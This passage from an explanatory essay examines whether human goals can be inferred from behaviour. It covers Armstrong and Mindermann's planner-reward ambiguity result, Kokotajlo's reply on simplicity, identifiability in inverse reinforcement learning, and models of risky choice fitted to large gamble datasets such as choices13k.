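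If Nora values her health and gives in to social pressure, one drink scores 0.6 for her and three score 0.1. In the reversed version, one drink scores −0.6 and three score −0.1, so three drinks are better for her than one. Her mistake is now having only one drink when she is alone, so the assistant should give her two more.

If we also assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, that would often be enough to choose the right sign. But Nora's behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, because it is about how her behaviour relates to her goals, and she would behave the same way under both versions.

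Opposite goals can sometimes explain the same behavior without such a perverse planner. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. If she judges by the odds, she expects to win, so she presumably wants the money. If she judges by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose, so she may want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, and calling is rational under each, given the corresponding belief about Bob's cards.

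Theories with identical predictions are common and do little harm in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but we could use either for predictions. With preferences, the choice matters because the assistant discards the planner, which it treats as a record of Nora's limitations, and acts only on the reward function. When one reader of the essay asked what difference this could make, another gave an example. An AI might correctly infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to need it. The same kind of reasoning could then lead it to conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it seek more, and that never having tried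 it is a mistake.

Armstrong opened *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, with "Humans have no values", though he added that this holds unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. The propositions prove less than this: the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, and any pair and its reverse differ in length by at most c bits. Simplicity therefore does not guarantee finding the sensible pair. Nora could still have definite goals, since the propositions concern only what someone could infer from her behaviour with a preference for short programs.

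They also don't prove that a mechanism description of Nora would be shorter than an agent description. The indifferent pair is in effect her policy with a zero reward attached, so it is about as long as the shortest program for her policy. But that program can work in any way. It could be a long list of cognitive effects, or it could store her goals and calculate how she pursues them.

### Attempts to rescue simplicity

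Several people have proposed other measures of simplicity, hoping to exclude the degenerate pairs. One such measure counts running time as well as length. The greedy pair is slow if written in the obvious way, because the planner has to score every possible action and each score requires running π again. A choice among fifty actions therefore takes fifty runs.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered two complexity measures that account for running time. One follows Levin's and adds one bit each time the running time doubles, while the other adds the running time itself. Fifty runs instead of one would add less than six bits under the first measure but could add a great deal under the second.

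Neither measure affects the indifferent pair. Its planner does not use the reward function, so it takes about as long to run as π, which a sensible pair also has to compute. The greedy pair can be almost as fast if its planner receives the program that calculates the reward instead of only the scores. The planner can then check whether the program has the form "score 1 if this is the action π gives, otherwise 0". If so, it runs π once and takes that action. This is something of a trick, and Armstrong and Mindermann only sketched the proof. But the indifferent pair does not need the trick, so penalizing running time would still leave at least one degenerate pair.

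Another idea is to limit the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. A limit on the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero. A limit on the planner's complexity favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners only have to find the highest or lowest score.

Requiring instead that the two parts be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly everything into one part, but a mixture of them can still meet the requirement. When Nora is alone, the reward is zero and the planner contains the rule for what she does. When she is with friends, the reward function gives a point to whatever she does and the planner takes the higher score. Her situations could be divided in any other simple way, and the shares adjusted until the two parts are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann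 said there was no reason to expect the sensible pair to be simpler than such a mixture, though they did not show that the mixture is shorter. They also said that most of the proposals of this kind they had heard came from a desire to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

Readers of Armstrong's informal version suggested further conditions. One wanted the reward function to be simple and the planner to be effective at achieving it. This excludes the indifferent pair, whose planner achieves nothing in particular. But the same reader then noticed that the condition tends to select things that are useful for almost any goal or by-products of pursuing it, such as increasing entropy, which people do whatever they are trying to achieve.

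Another reader thought ordinary examples would be enough. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself, and he argued that this was reason enough to discard any reward function that favoured the stabbing or was indifferent between the two. Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But many others remain, and he expected a lot of them to be simpler than the sensible one. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing out the sensible reward function by hand. The reader replied that each example excludes whole classes of reward functions, not just one, and they did not reach agreement. The reader had a point, but his test uses more than simplicity, because it also depends on the normative assumption, however obvious, that making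 the sandwich was not a mistake.

It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to real learning systems, which do not search all possible programs for the shortest. They usually favour simple models through regularisation, for example by penalising large weights in a neural network. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, though he still considered it suggestive. Regularisation might favour sensible pairs, but someone would have to show that it does.

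### Why more observation does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning had an ambiguity problem long before this result, but more observation can reduce that older ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided it into two parts. One part is only a matter of representation. Which behaviour is best doesn't change if we add the same amount to every reward, or multiply every reward by the same positive number, as when we count money in cents instead of dollars. No experiment can rule out that every reward is zero, so Amin and Singh asked for the right answer only when the person's rewards are not all equal.

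Amin and Singh called the remaining ambiguity experimental. Suppose Nora goes to the same bar every Friday, where her friends meet and a band plays. Even if we assume she chooses well, we can't tell whether she goes for the friends or the band. On a Friday when the friends meet somewhere else, her choice will show which matters more to her. They proved that if the experimenter can arrange the environment freely, a few well-chosen experiments are enough to find the reward function, apart from its units.

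Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the same problem for a form of noisy rationality that takes future rewards into account. With n situations and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. So n numbers remain free, one for each situation. For Nora's two situations and two actions, her policy supplies two of the four numbers. The reward functions that fit are all those of the form

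R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations, s′. Here λ sets how random the person's choices are, γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. The function v gives each situation any number at all. Cao and colleagues showed that if one can observe the same person under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, the reward function is fixed except for an added constant.

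If v is zero and λ is one, the formula reduces to log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust (2026) call the trivial estimator in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If Nora has three drinks on 90% of her evenings with friends and one drink on the rest, it assigns three drinks a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.11, and one drink a reward of log 0.1, or about −2.30. It fits her behaviour perfectly and implies that she chooses optimally. Like the greedy pair, it just copies her behaviour into the reward function, but an experiment can show that it is wrong. If the consequences of her actions change, the trivial estimator and her true reward function will in general predict different behaviour, and her choices will show which prediction is right.

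All these results assume that we already know how reward leads to behaviour. If we don't, observing someone in a new environment no longer clearly shows what they want. Suppose Nora's friends go to the cinema one Friday and she goes with them. If she chooses well, she wanted their company more than the band, but if she gives in to pressure, she may have preferred to stay and listen. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the assistant already has her behaviour in every situation, including this one, and the degenerate pairs fit all of it. Under the greedy pair, she gets another point for going to the cinema.

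Later researchers have generally accepted this. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) concluded from it that any method for inferring rewards must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. They took the second approach and trained a neural network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with its reward function. The network then predicts the reward function for new behaviour of the same kind, and does so well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are poor. But the training examples require known rewards, which researchers have for tasks they set a robot arm but not for Nora's Fridays.

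## Is "goals plus planning" the shortest way to generate human behaviour?

The proof that degenerate pairs are short matters much less if the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum, and gave three arguments. They called them "mostly qualitative" because they had no formal definition of the sensible pair. They meant only a pair that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they thought that anyone who could formalize this would probably have solved the whole problem.

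### Why the sensible pair might be long

One argument is that the sensible pair of planner and reward function has to contain the exact size of every bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is an example of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement. The planner must specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Given the planner and the reward function, one could calculate how much worse the person does in any situation than they could have done, so the pair must contain a great deal of numerical information about bias. This is easy to overlook because people judge each other's mistakes with so little effort. Armstrong and Mindermann compared this ability to social skills,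 which come easily to people but are very hard to program.

A long pair is a problem only if the policy itself has a shorter program, so they also argued that the pair contains information the policy lacks. Their evidence was that people disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Any division of Nora's policy into goals and mistakes would therefore reflect the culture, personality and recent history of whoever made it, and that information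 is not in her policy.

Finally, people have argued about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. Revealed preference theory is the most explicit attempt, but taken literally it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't want it. Philosophers have suggested other methods, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they agree. Armstrong and Mindermann considered all of these underdefined and disputed. They took the long failure as evidence, but not proof, that the problem is hard.

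### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this shows that the sensible pair is longer than its rivals. He said the argument had to refute what he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the claim that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy.

The hypothesis is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Every degenerate pair contains a program for π. If the shortest such program works by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward function, then the shortest version of each degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus some extra instructions. A search that starts with the shortest programs would then reach the sensible pair first.

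The example below compares the two possibilities using invented lengths in bits, and ignores the few bits needed to run a planner on a reward function.

| | If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true | If the conjecture is true |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Degenerate pair | 1,000,300 | 1,000,300 |
| Sensible pair | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |

Under a simplicity prior, the sensible pair is 2³⁰⁰ times as probable as the degenerate pair in the first case, while the degenerate pair is 2⁴⁹⁷⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one in the second.

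Kokotajlo answered the argument about the size of biases by saying that a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest. A brain is a huge, messy network in a varied environment, so any program that reproduces its behaviour will be long. Because of anchoring, for example, Nora would offer different amounts for a box of chocolates after seeing a high or a low number. Both offers are part of her policy, so every program for her policy has to produce them, whether or not it treats either as a mistake.

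He answered the argument about extra information by pointing out that every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy itself. Many programs have the same output, so choosing one, even the shortest, specifies more than the output does. For example, "20 digits of 9s" is shorter than the row of nines it describes, but it also contains the spelling of "digits", which the row doesn't. So a description can contain more information in this sense without being longer.

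This is correct, but it doesn't fully deal with the disagreements about rationality. If Americans and Indians divide Nora's policy differently, the two divisions can't both be the shortest program. Kokotajlo could say that one group is wrong, just as people can be wrong about physics. But then the sensible pair could no longer be defined as whichever pair agrees with human judgement, and would need another definition.

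He noted that physicists haven't finished their long search either, and that they don't work by listing theories in order of length. Nobody has come close to finding the shortest program for a person's policy, so nobody has been able to check whether it contains goals. The failure to find a simple recipe is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Kokotajlo argued only that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't refuted his hypothesis. He didn't believe it himself, and he suspected that simplicity isn't enough, partly because very short programs can do bizarre things. A program could simulate a universe with simple laws until it produces intelligent beings, who then simulate our universe and write out Nora's policy. The program would then only have to find and copy what they wrote. It might take fewer bits than any description of Nora's mind, but it would take an unimaginably long time to run,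 so he thought a speed prior might suit a finite mind better. Armstrong replied that a speed prior doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either, and Kokotajlo answered that the sensible pair might still be the simplest by that measure.

He was more hopeful about everyday judgements of motive. Suppose someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. Perhaps they do care, and each fact has a separate explanation. Or perhaps they want other people to think they care, which explains all three. Someone who prefers the second account because it is simpler is using something like Occam's razor to infer what a person wants. But both accounts are sensible pairs, so the example doesn't show that simplicity can rule out the degenerate ones.

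### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much, because a version of it applies to physics. Physicists explain the sequence of events in the universe, E, with laws, L, and initial conditions, C, such that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also satisfy this equation. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with the single law that E then happens. Or the initial conditions could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Either pair can contain the shortest program for E, so neither is much longer than the true laws and initial conditions.

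These pairs imply the same actual events but differ on what would have happened if conditions had been different. Kokotajlo's example was whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. With the void and its single law, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. Most people think simplicity can, in principle, lead physicists to the real laws instead of these pairs. If they are right, the existence of short degenerate pairs can't be enough to show that Occam's razor fails.

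Armstrong thought the two cases were very different, because physicists with unlimited data and perfect reasoning would have solved their problem, while someone looking for Nora's preferences would still have to decide what counts as a mistake. Kokotajlo replied that physicists who knew every event would also want to answer questions about what might have happened, and would need to separate laws from initial conditions to answer them.

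Another participant in the discussion found a clearer difference. The laws of physics turn each state of the universe into the next, so a record of events shows the same laws applied to countless different inputs. Nora's planner only ever receives one reward function, from which it produces one policy. She plans in many situations, so a short program for her policy may well reuse some planning code, but the shortest program need not keep the planner separate from the reward function. The comparison with physics therefore rebuts the claim that degenerate pairs alone make simplicity useless, but it gives no reason to expect a planner and a reward function at the core of human behaviour.

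### The bias function

Armstrong's main reply concerned what he called the bias function, b, which gives the size of a person's error in every situation. The sensible pair can be used to calculate both Nora's policy and her bias function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both. In symbols, with c a small constant,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) − c.

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity divides the right-hand side into two parts. Apart from another small constant,

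K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy and K(b | π*) is the number of extra bits needed to produce the bias function once one has that program. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions, such as zero everywhere, so they need almost no extra bits. Armstrong expected the sensible pair to need a lot.

He compared the pairs to two compressed files. One unzips to a picture, which represents the policy, and perhaps a small blank image. The other unzips to the same picture and a large, complicated second image, which represents the bias function. If this second image is at least partly independent of the picture, the second file must be larger.

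Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, since under his hypothesis the two images are not independent. Suppose the first picture shows a room, and the second shows how far away each point in the room is. If the best way to compress the first picture is to store a three-dimensional model of the room and draw it from one side, adding the distances takes very little extra data. If storing the picture as patches of colour takes less data, the distances have to be stored separately. The file comparison alone can't determine which is the case. Armstrong's inequality is sound, but his conclusion requires K(b | π*) to be large, and under Kokotajlo's hypothesis it is not.

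Armstrong accepted that the bias function might follow from the policy in some simple way, but he said this claim needed support and that the lack of a known derivation was evidence against it. This evidence is weak too, because a derivation can be short to write but impossible to carry out in practice. Given Nora's policy and the length of π*, a computer could run every program of that length in parallel until one of them output the policy. The instructions take a few lines of code, plus about 20 bits to state a length of around a million. If Kokotajlo is right, the program it finds will contain her planner and her reward function. But the search would never finish, so people would have failed to find the bias function this way whether or not he is right.

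Kokotajlo's argument also has a gap. Even if the shortest program contains something like a value, it may not determine what counts as an error. As an invented example, suppose Nora sees a random number between 0 and 99 and then makes an offer in dollars for a box of chocolates. Her offers fit the formula 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (the number). The natural interpretation is that the box is worth $10 to her and that her offer shifts towards the number she saw. On that interpretation, her offer of $18 after seeing 90 is $8 too much, and her offer of $10 after seeing 10 is exactly right.

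But 9 + 0.1 × (the number) gives the same offers and is shorter. If the 9 is what the box is worth to her, she overpays by $9 in one offer and $1 in the other. The first formula might do better on more of her behaviour, for instance if its 10 also helped to predict how far she would walk to buy the box. A goal can shorten a program when one stored value explains many different choices. Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo offered data on whether this happens often enough in a real person.

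The reversed pair is a further problem. Armstrong said that simplicity can't distinguish the sensible planner-reward pair from the one with both signs reversed. Kokotajlo replied that someone could add a double negation to any theory, yet Occam's razor still works well enough. Adding two minus signs does make a program a few bits longer. But a planner that minimises a function is as easy to write as one that maximises it, and if that function is read as the reward, the minimising program describes a person who always seeks the worst outcome. Small details of the programming language could determine which program is shorter, so Kokotajlo's hypothesis would have to be accurate almost to the bit to settle the sign of the reward.

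Armstrong later restated his case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he wrote that human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour does, and more than the full policy. When a reader asked whether that was true, the reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. Armstrong also said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be of this kind. But this explanation is short only because it leaves out the reward function. A program for Nora must also include a reward function that makes everything she does optimal, and in the greedy pair that function contains her whole policy. The reply therefore assumes that her policy has a shorter program than the sensible pair, which is the point in dispute.

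There may be a much shorter way to get from the policy to a bias function. Nora's policy includes her answer to any question, such as whether last Friday's third drink was a mistake. A short program could query the policy for whether her action in each situation was a mistake. Another participant suggested that statements like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" should exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that the degenerate pairs reproduce statements like any other action, so someone still has to decide whether to believe the statements.

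But this reply is about whether to trust her answers, not how many bits it takes to collect them. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that such answers vary with how and when someone asks. If there is a short description of the right conditions for asking, deriving the bias function from the policy would take few extra bits, and their conjecture would be false. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) described an optimistic scenario in which an AI needs only a few normative assumptions to identify what people want. This does not necessarily contradict the conjecture, because a short assumption can draw on knowledge from elsewhere. In the restatement, he suggested telling the AI to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The missing information would then come from that research rather than from Nora's policy.

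### A program without goals

Both sides had been comparing planner-reward pairs, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour might not contain one. A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply expected this, and said they would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour. If people have no such reward, the simplest way to predict them doesn't involve planners and rewards, and some large number N of pairs will be about as complex as the sensible one. The chance that the sensible pair is the simplest is then about 1/N, or practically zero.

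Kokotajlo answered that theories can be similar in complexity without being equal. Adding a small twist to a good theory gives another of similar length, but the twisted version is always a little longer, so a search for the simplest theory won't return it. This argument favours the sensible pair if the N rivals are variations on it, as the degenerate pairs are under his hypothesis, but not if they are variations on a program without goals. The estimate of 1/N therefore depends on how the brain produces behaviour, and the commenter gave an opinion about that rather than evidence.

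Armstrong had earlier described a tiny agent whose program clearly contains no goal. The agent can press button A or B, and an outsider can press button X. Its whole program is to press A until someone presses X, then B until someone presses X again, and so on, and to shut down after a large number of turns. At least three goals fit this behaviour. The agent may want to press A, with X overriding its wishes. It may want to press B, with X releasing it from something like a social obligation to press A. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. Adding any of these goals would make the description longer without predicting anything new.

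People are far more complicated, and a goal can replace a long list of rules for complicated behaviour, as it did for the AlphaGo network. "She wants to get to work" covers whatever Nora does when her usual station is closed, whether she walks to another, takes a bus or rings a friend with a car. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that a reward function is usually a much more succinct description of a task than a policy, especially when the task requires planning. This is probably the best reason to take Kokotajlo's hypothesis seriously. But their comparison leaves out the planner, which the sensible pair has to include along with all its biases. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the planner could be complex while the reward function stayed simple, and that only the reward function was needed. The answer would then be short to state, but that wouldn't help an assistant find it, because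 every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the same policy.

A computer experiment shows how a practical learning method can fail even when behaviour does come from a planner and a reward function. Shah described it in a 2020 conversation with Filan. He and his colleagues simulated people with biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to imitate their planner while also learning their rewards. They used a single network for all the tasks, which worked rather like a simplicity prior on the planner because neural networks tend to favour simple functions. With no further assumptions, the learned planner and rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were arbitrary. Acting on them earned about zero true reward on average, as one would expect from random rewards.

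Shah's team then tried adding information. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for some tasks so that it could learn the planner from those. In another, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adjust to the simulated people. Shah said this second version seemed to work reasonably well. The failure without these additions is evidence against relying on ordinary training's bias toward simplicity. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because training a network is not a search for the shortest program, and in a small grid world even a degenerate description may add very little length.

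Kokotajlo expected the true generator of human behaviour to fit neither pattern neatly. He thought better theories of the brain would introduce new concepts, and that the simplest program would have many components instead of one planner and one reward function. People would have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. Nora's program might contain a craving, a habit of keeping pace with her friends, a plan to go running in the morning and a wish to be good company. It would still be unclear whether the habit is part of what she values or an obstacle to it. Kokotajlo thought such debates might be impossible to settle unless people first agreed on what rationality is.

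## Do human choices fit a utility function, a list of biases, or something between?

Armstrong and Kokotajlo had no way to measure the shortest program for a whole person, but in narrow laboratory tasks researchers have recorded enough decisions to compare different kinds of description directly. The data are especially good for choices between gambles, where researchers know every payoff and probability that people saw. *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior* (Bhatia, Loomes and Read, 2021) noted that researchers had proposed hundreds of distinct models of how people choose, with much redundancy among them.

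### Three formulas and one gamble

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem as an example. Option A pays $27 for sure. Option B pays $25 with probability 0.9 and $92 with probability 0.1.

The simplest theory ranks gambles by expected value,

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ is its probability. Option B has an expected value of 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70, so someone who followed this rule would take it.

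Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility, u(x), which is how much the person values it:

V = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ).

The function u usually flattens as payoffs grow, so the tenth dollar adds more than the hundredth. For a person with u(x) = √x, option B scores 5.46 and option A scores 5.20. Option B is worth $29.80 to this person, because a sure payment of that amount would also score 5.46. A much more cautious person, with u(x) = −1/x, values option B at $26.96 and so takes the $27 from option A.

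Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also transforms the probabilities:

V = Σ π(pᵢ)u(xᵢ).

Here u applies to gains and losses and is steeper for losses, so losing $10 counts for more than winning $10, an effect called loss aversion. The function π turns each probability into a decision weight, and it typically gives unlikely events more weight than their probability. A later version, cumulative prospect theory, ranks the payoffs before assigning weights, so that for gains the weights add up to one. The table uses u(x) = √x for both versions, and an invented π with π(0.1) = 0.19 and π(0.9) = 0.71.

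| Theory | Weight on $25 | Weight on $92 | Sure amount that option B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.90 | 0.10 | $31.70 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 0.90 | 0.10 | $29.80 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = −1/x | 0.90 | 0.10 | $26.96 |
| Prospect theory | 0.71 | 0.19 | $28.86 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.81 | 0.19 | $34.49 |

To turn these values into predictions, researchers usually add noisy rationality, the assumption that people are more likely to choose the better option but don't always do so. With expected value and β = 0.2 per dollar, for example, 72% of people would take option B.

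Other descriptions of the same choice use no utility function. One rule is to take the option whose worst payoff is higher, and another is to take the option that is more likely to pay more. Both lead to the $27, because option B pays less than that nine times out of ten. The BEAST model (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) combines the utility and rule-based approaches. According to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), it explains choices mainly by sensitivity to expected value and to the probability of regret, and to a lesser extent by four other mechanisms. In this problem, option B has the higher expected value, but option A is less likely to cause regret.

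Suppose Nora takes the $27. She may dislike risk as much as someone with u(x) = −1/x, in which case an assistant that manages her savings should keep them somewhere safe. Or she may want as much money as possible and use a rule that costs her $4.70 on average in this problem. Prospect theory doesn't resolve this. Researchers could put π in the planner and u in the reward function, but u includes loss aversion, and it is not obvious whether Nora's loss aversion is a preference or a mistake.

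### Nearly ten thousand gambles

A single choice problem can't distinguish these theories, and for a long time researchers had only a few dozen or a few hundred problems to test them on. In a 2015 competition, won by a model called BEAST, entrants had 90 problems to learn from. Ho and Griffiths report that models by psychologists and economists generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning in that competition.

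The choices13k dataset is far larger. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, collected from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each participant was paid according to their choice in one randomly selected problem.

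Peterson and colleagues kept each theory's formula but had a neural network learn the shapes of u and π, rather than choosing the curves by hand. This gave each theory its best chance of predicting people's choices. They then removed restrictions one at a time and tested each model on about 1,000 problems that were not used to train it. The table shows how often each model predicted the option most people chose.

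| Model | What can affect the value of a gamble | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | Its payoffs, transformed, and its true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | Its payoffs and probabilities, both transformed | 82.33% |
| Mixture of Theories | Transformations that depend on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

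The biggest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative. In expected utility theory and prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. If the value of option B changes when a different gamble replaces the sure $27, no fixed score for option B will predict every choice. Models that allow this can describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. One could still write a utility function that scores "option B when A is the alternative", much as finer descriptions made Thoma's tea drinker consistent, but each such distinction makes the function longer.

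Expected utility still did well. Its best version predicted the majority choice in about 81 out of 100 problems, and removing every restriction added fewer than four. The models differ more in how closely they predict the share of people choosing each option. Zhu and colleagues report a mean squared error on test problems of 0.0113 for the Mixture of Theories and 0.0204 for prospect theory with learned functions. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 11 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

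The Mixture of Theories has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion. It also has two weighting functions, one that is linear in probability and one that gives low probabilities extra weight. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend these functions. For utility, the blend is

u(x) = m u₁(x) + (1 − m) u₂(x),

where m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the problem. The largest and smallest payoffs, and how much the payoffs varied, were the best predictors of which utility function the model used. If every payoff of one gamble is better than every payoff of the other, the model ignores all four functions. It predicts that a fixed proportion of people will take the worse gamble, and it learns this proportion from the data.

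This model combines an agent description with a mechanism description. Its utility and weighting functions come from theories of agents. The networks that blend these functions map features of a problem directly to a way of valuing money, without reference to a goal. The fixed error rate doesn't involve a goal either.

The part without a goal determines which utility function applies, which makes it hard to infer what a person values. Suppose Nora can take a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10. If she weighs gains and losses equally, the bet is worth $1 to her and she accepts. If she counts losses double, it is worth −$4 and she refuses. A model that predicts when she will accept and when she will refuse still doesn't show which valuation an assistant should treat as hers.

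A person can use two utility functions to pursue a single goal. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that a person who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible needs different utility functions in different environments, such as one where wealth grows by fixed amounts and one where it multiplies. They estimated a utility function for people in each environment and concluded that the theory predicted their choices. If so, people whose preferences seem unstable may be pursuing the same goal throughout. But the Mixture of Theories learned its switching from people's choices, not from such a goal, so showing that this goal explains the switching would take separate evidence.

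Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, classified the reasons people wrote down for their risky choices. These reasons varied more with the structure of the problem than from person to person, and 95% of the time they implied the choice the person made. They also gave a simpler account of how people decided than reasons inferred from choices alone. This supports asking people for their reasons, although a person could still have made up a matching reason after choosing.

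### The best predictor may not be the shortest description

Peterson and colleagues tested their models on unseen problems, which penalises a model that has only memorised its training data. But this test doesn't measure how long a model's description is, so a network with a million parameters can pass it as easily as a short formula.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) comes closer to comparing lengths. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit the data and records the most accurate one at each level of complexity. On choices13k, the search rediscovered expected utility at a complexity of 14 and prospect theory at 30. The best formula it found, at a complexity of 38, transforms payoffs and probabilities as prospect theory does but counts only each gamble's advantage over the other. The search's version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority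 choices, about as many as the version with neural networks, so writing the theory as a short formula lost very little accuracy.

At the other extreme, *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports a network with 2,273 parameters that reached an error of about 0.014 on the same dataset. A rough calculation shows whether its accuracy justifies its length. At 16 bits per parameter, the network takes about 36,000 bits, while a formula takes perhaps a few hundred. If the formula has the same error as neural prospect theory, 0.0204, the network reduces the squared error by 0.0064. This saves approximately 0.0064 / (2p(1 − p) ln 2) bits per decision, where p is the share of people choosing an option, or 0.018 bits for an even split. The network would therefore need about two million decisions to make up for its length, and the dataset contains just over one million.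 If 8 bits per parameter are enough, it would need about one million.

So on choices13k, a formula with a utility function and a network without one seem to give descriptions of similar total length, although the network is clearly more accurate. This estimate ignores differences between the test sets and treats every decision as independent. With more data of the same kind, the network would give the shorter description. Similarly, Peterson and colleagues found that theories by human researchers did better on small datasets and worse on large ones, and concluded that theories will have to become more complex as data accumulate.

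More data helps only if it reflects the choices being predicted, however. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on choices13k, an online dataset, predicted laboratory choices poorly, and that networks trained on laboratory choices did badly on choices13k. The two groups of people differed most where one gamble was plainly better, meaning that it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. In 95% of these laboratory problems, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

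Thomas and colleagues took a network trained on laboratory data and assumed that 27.6% of the online participants were guessing and that everyone else's choices were somewhat noisier. These two adjustments reduced the error on choices13k from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half the gap to networks trained on choices13k itself. Some of the structure in choices13k may therefore reflect inattention rather than attitudes to risk. The fixed error rate in the Mixture of Theories, which applies only when one gamble is obviously better, is a likely example.

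Group averages can also mislead about individuals. Suppose half of a group always maximises expected value and the other half always picks the option with the better worst payoff. The group's average choices would look like those of someone who blends the two strategies, even though each person consistently uses one. *To each their own theory* (2023) fitted many theories to individuals and found that almost every theory was the best description of some subgroup, though the Mixture of Theories still explained the most. Peterson and colleagues also found that the Mixture of Theories predicted individuals slightly better than prospect theory, with an error of 0.058 compared with 0.063. Most of its large advantage in predicting groups therefore doesn't carry over to predicting a single person, which is what an assistant would need to do.

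### Programs found by automated search

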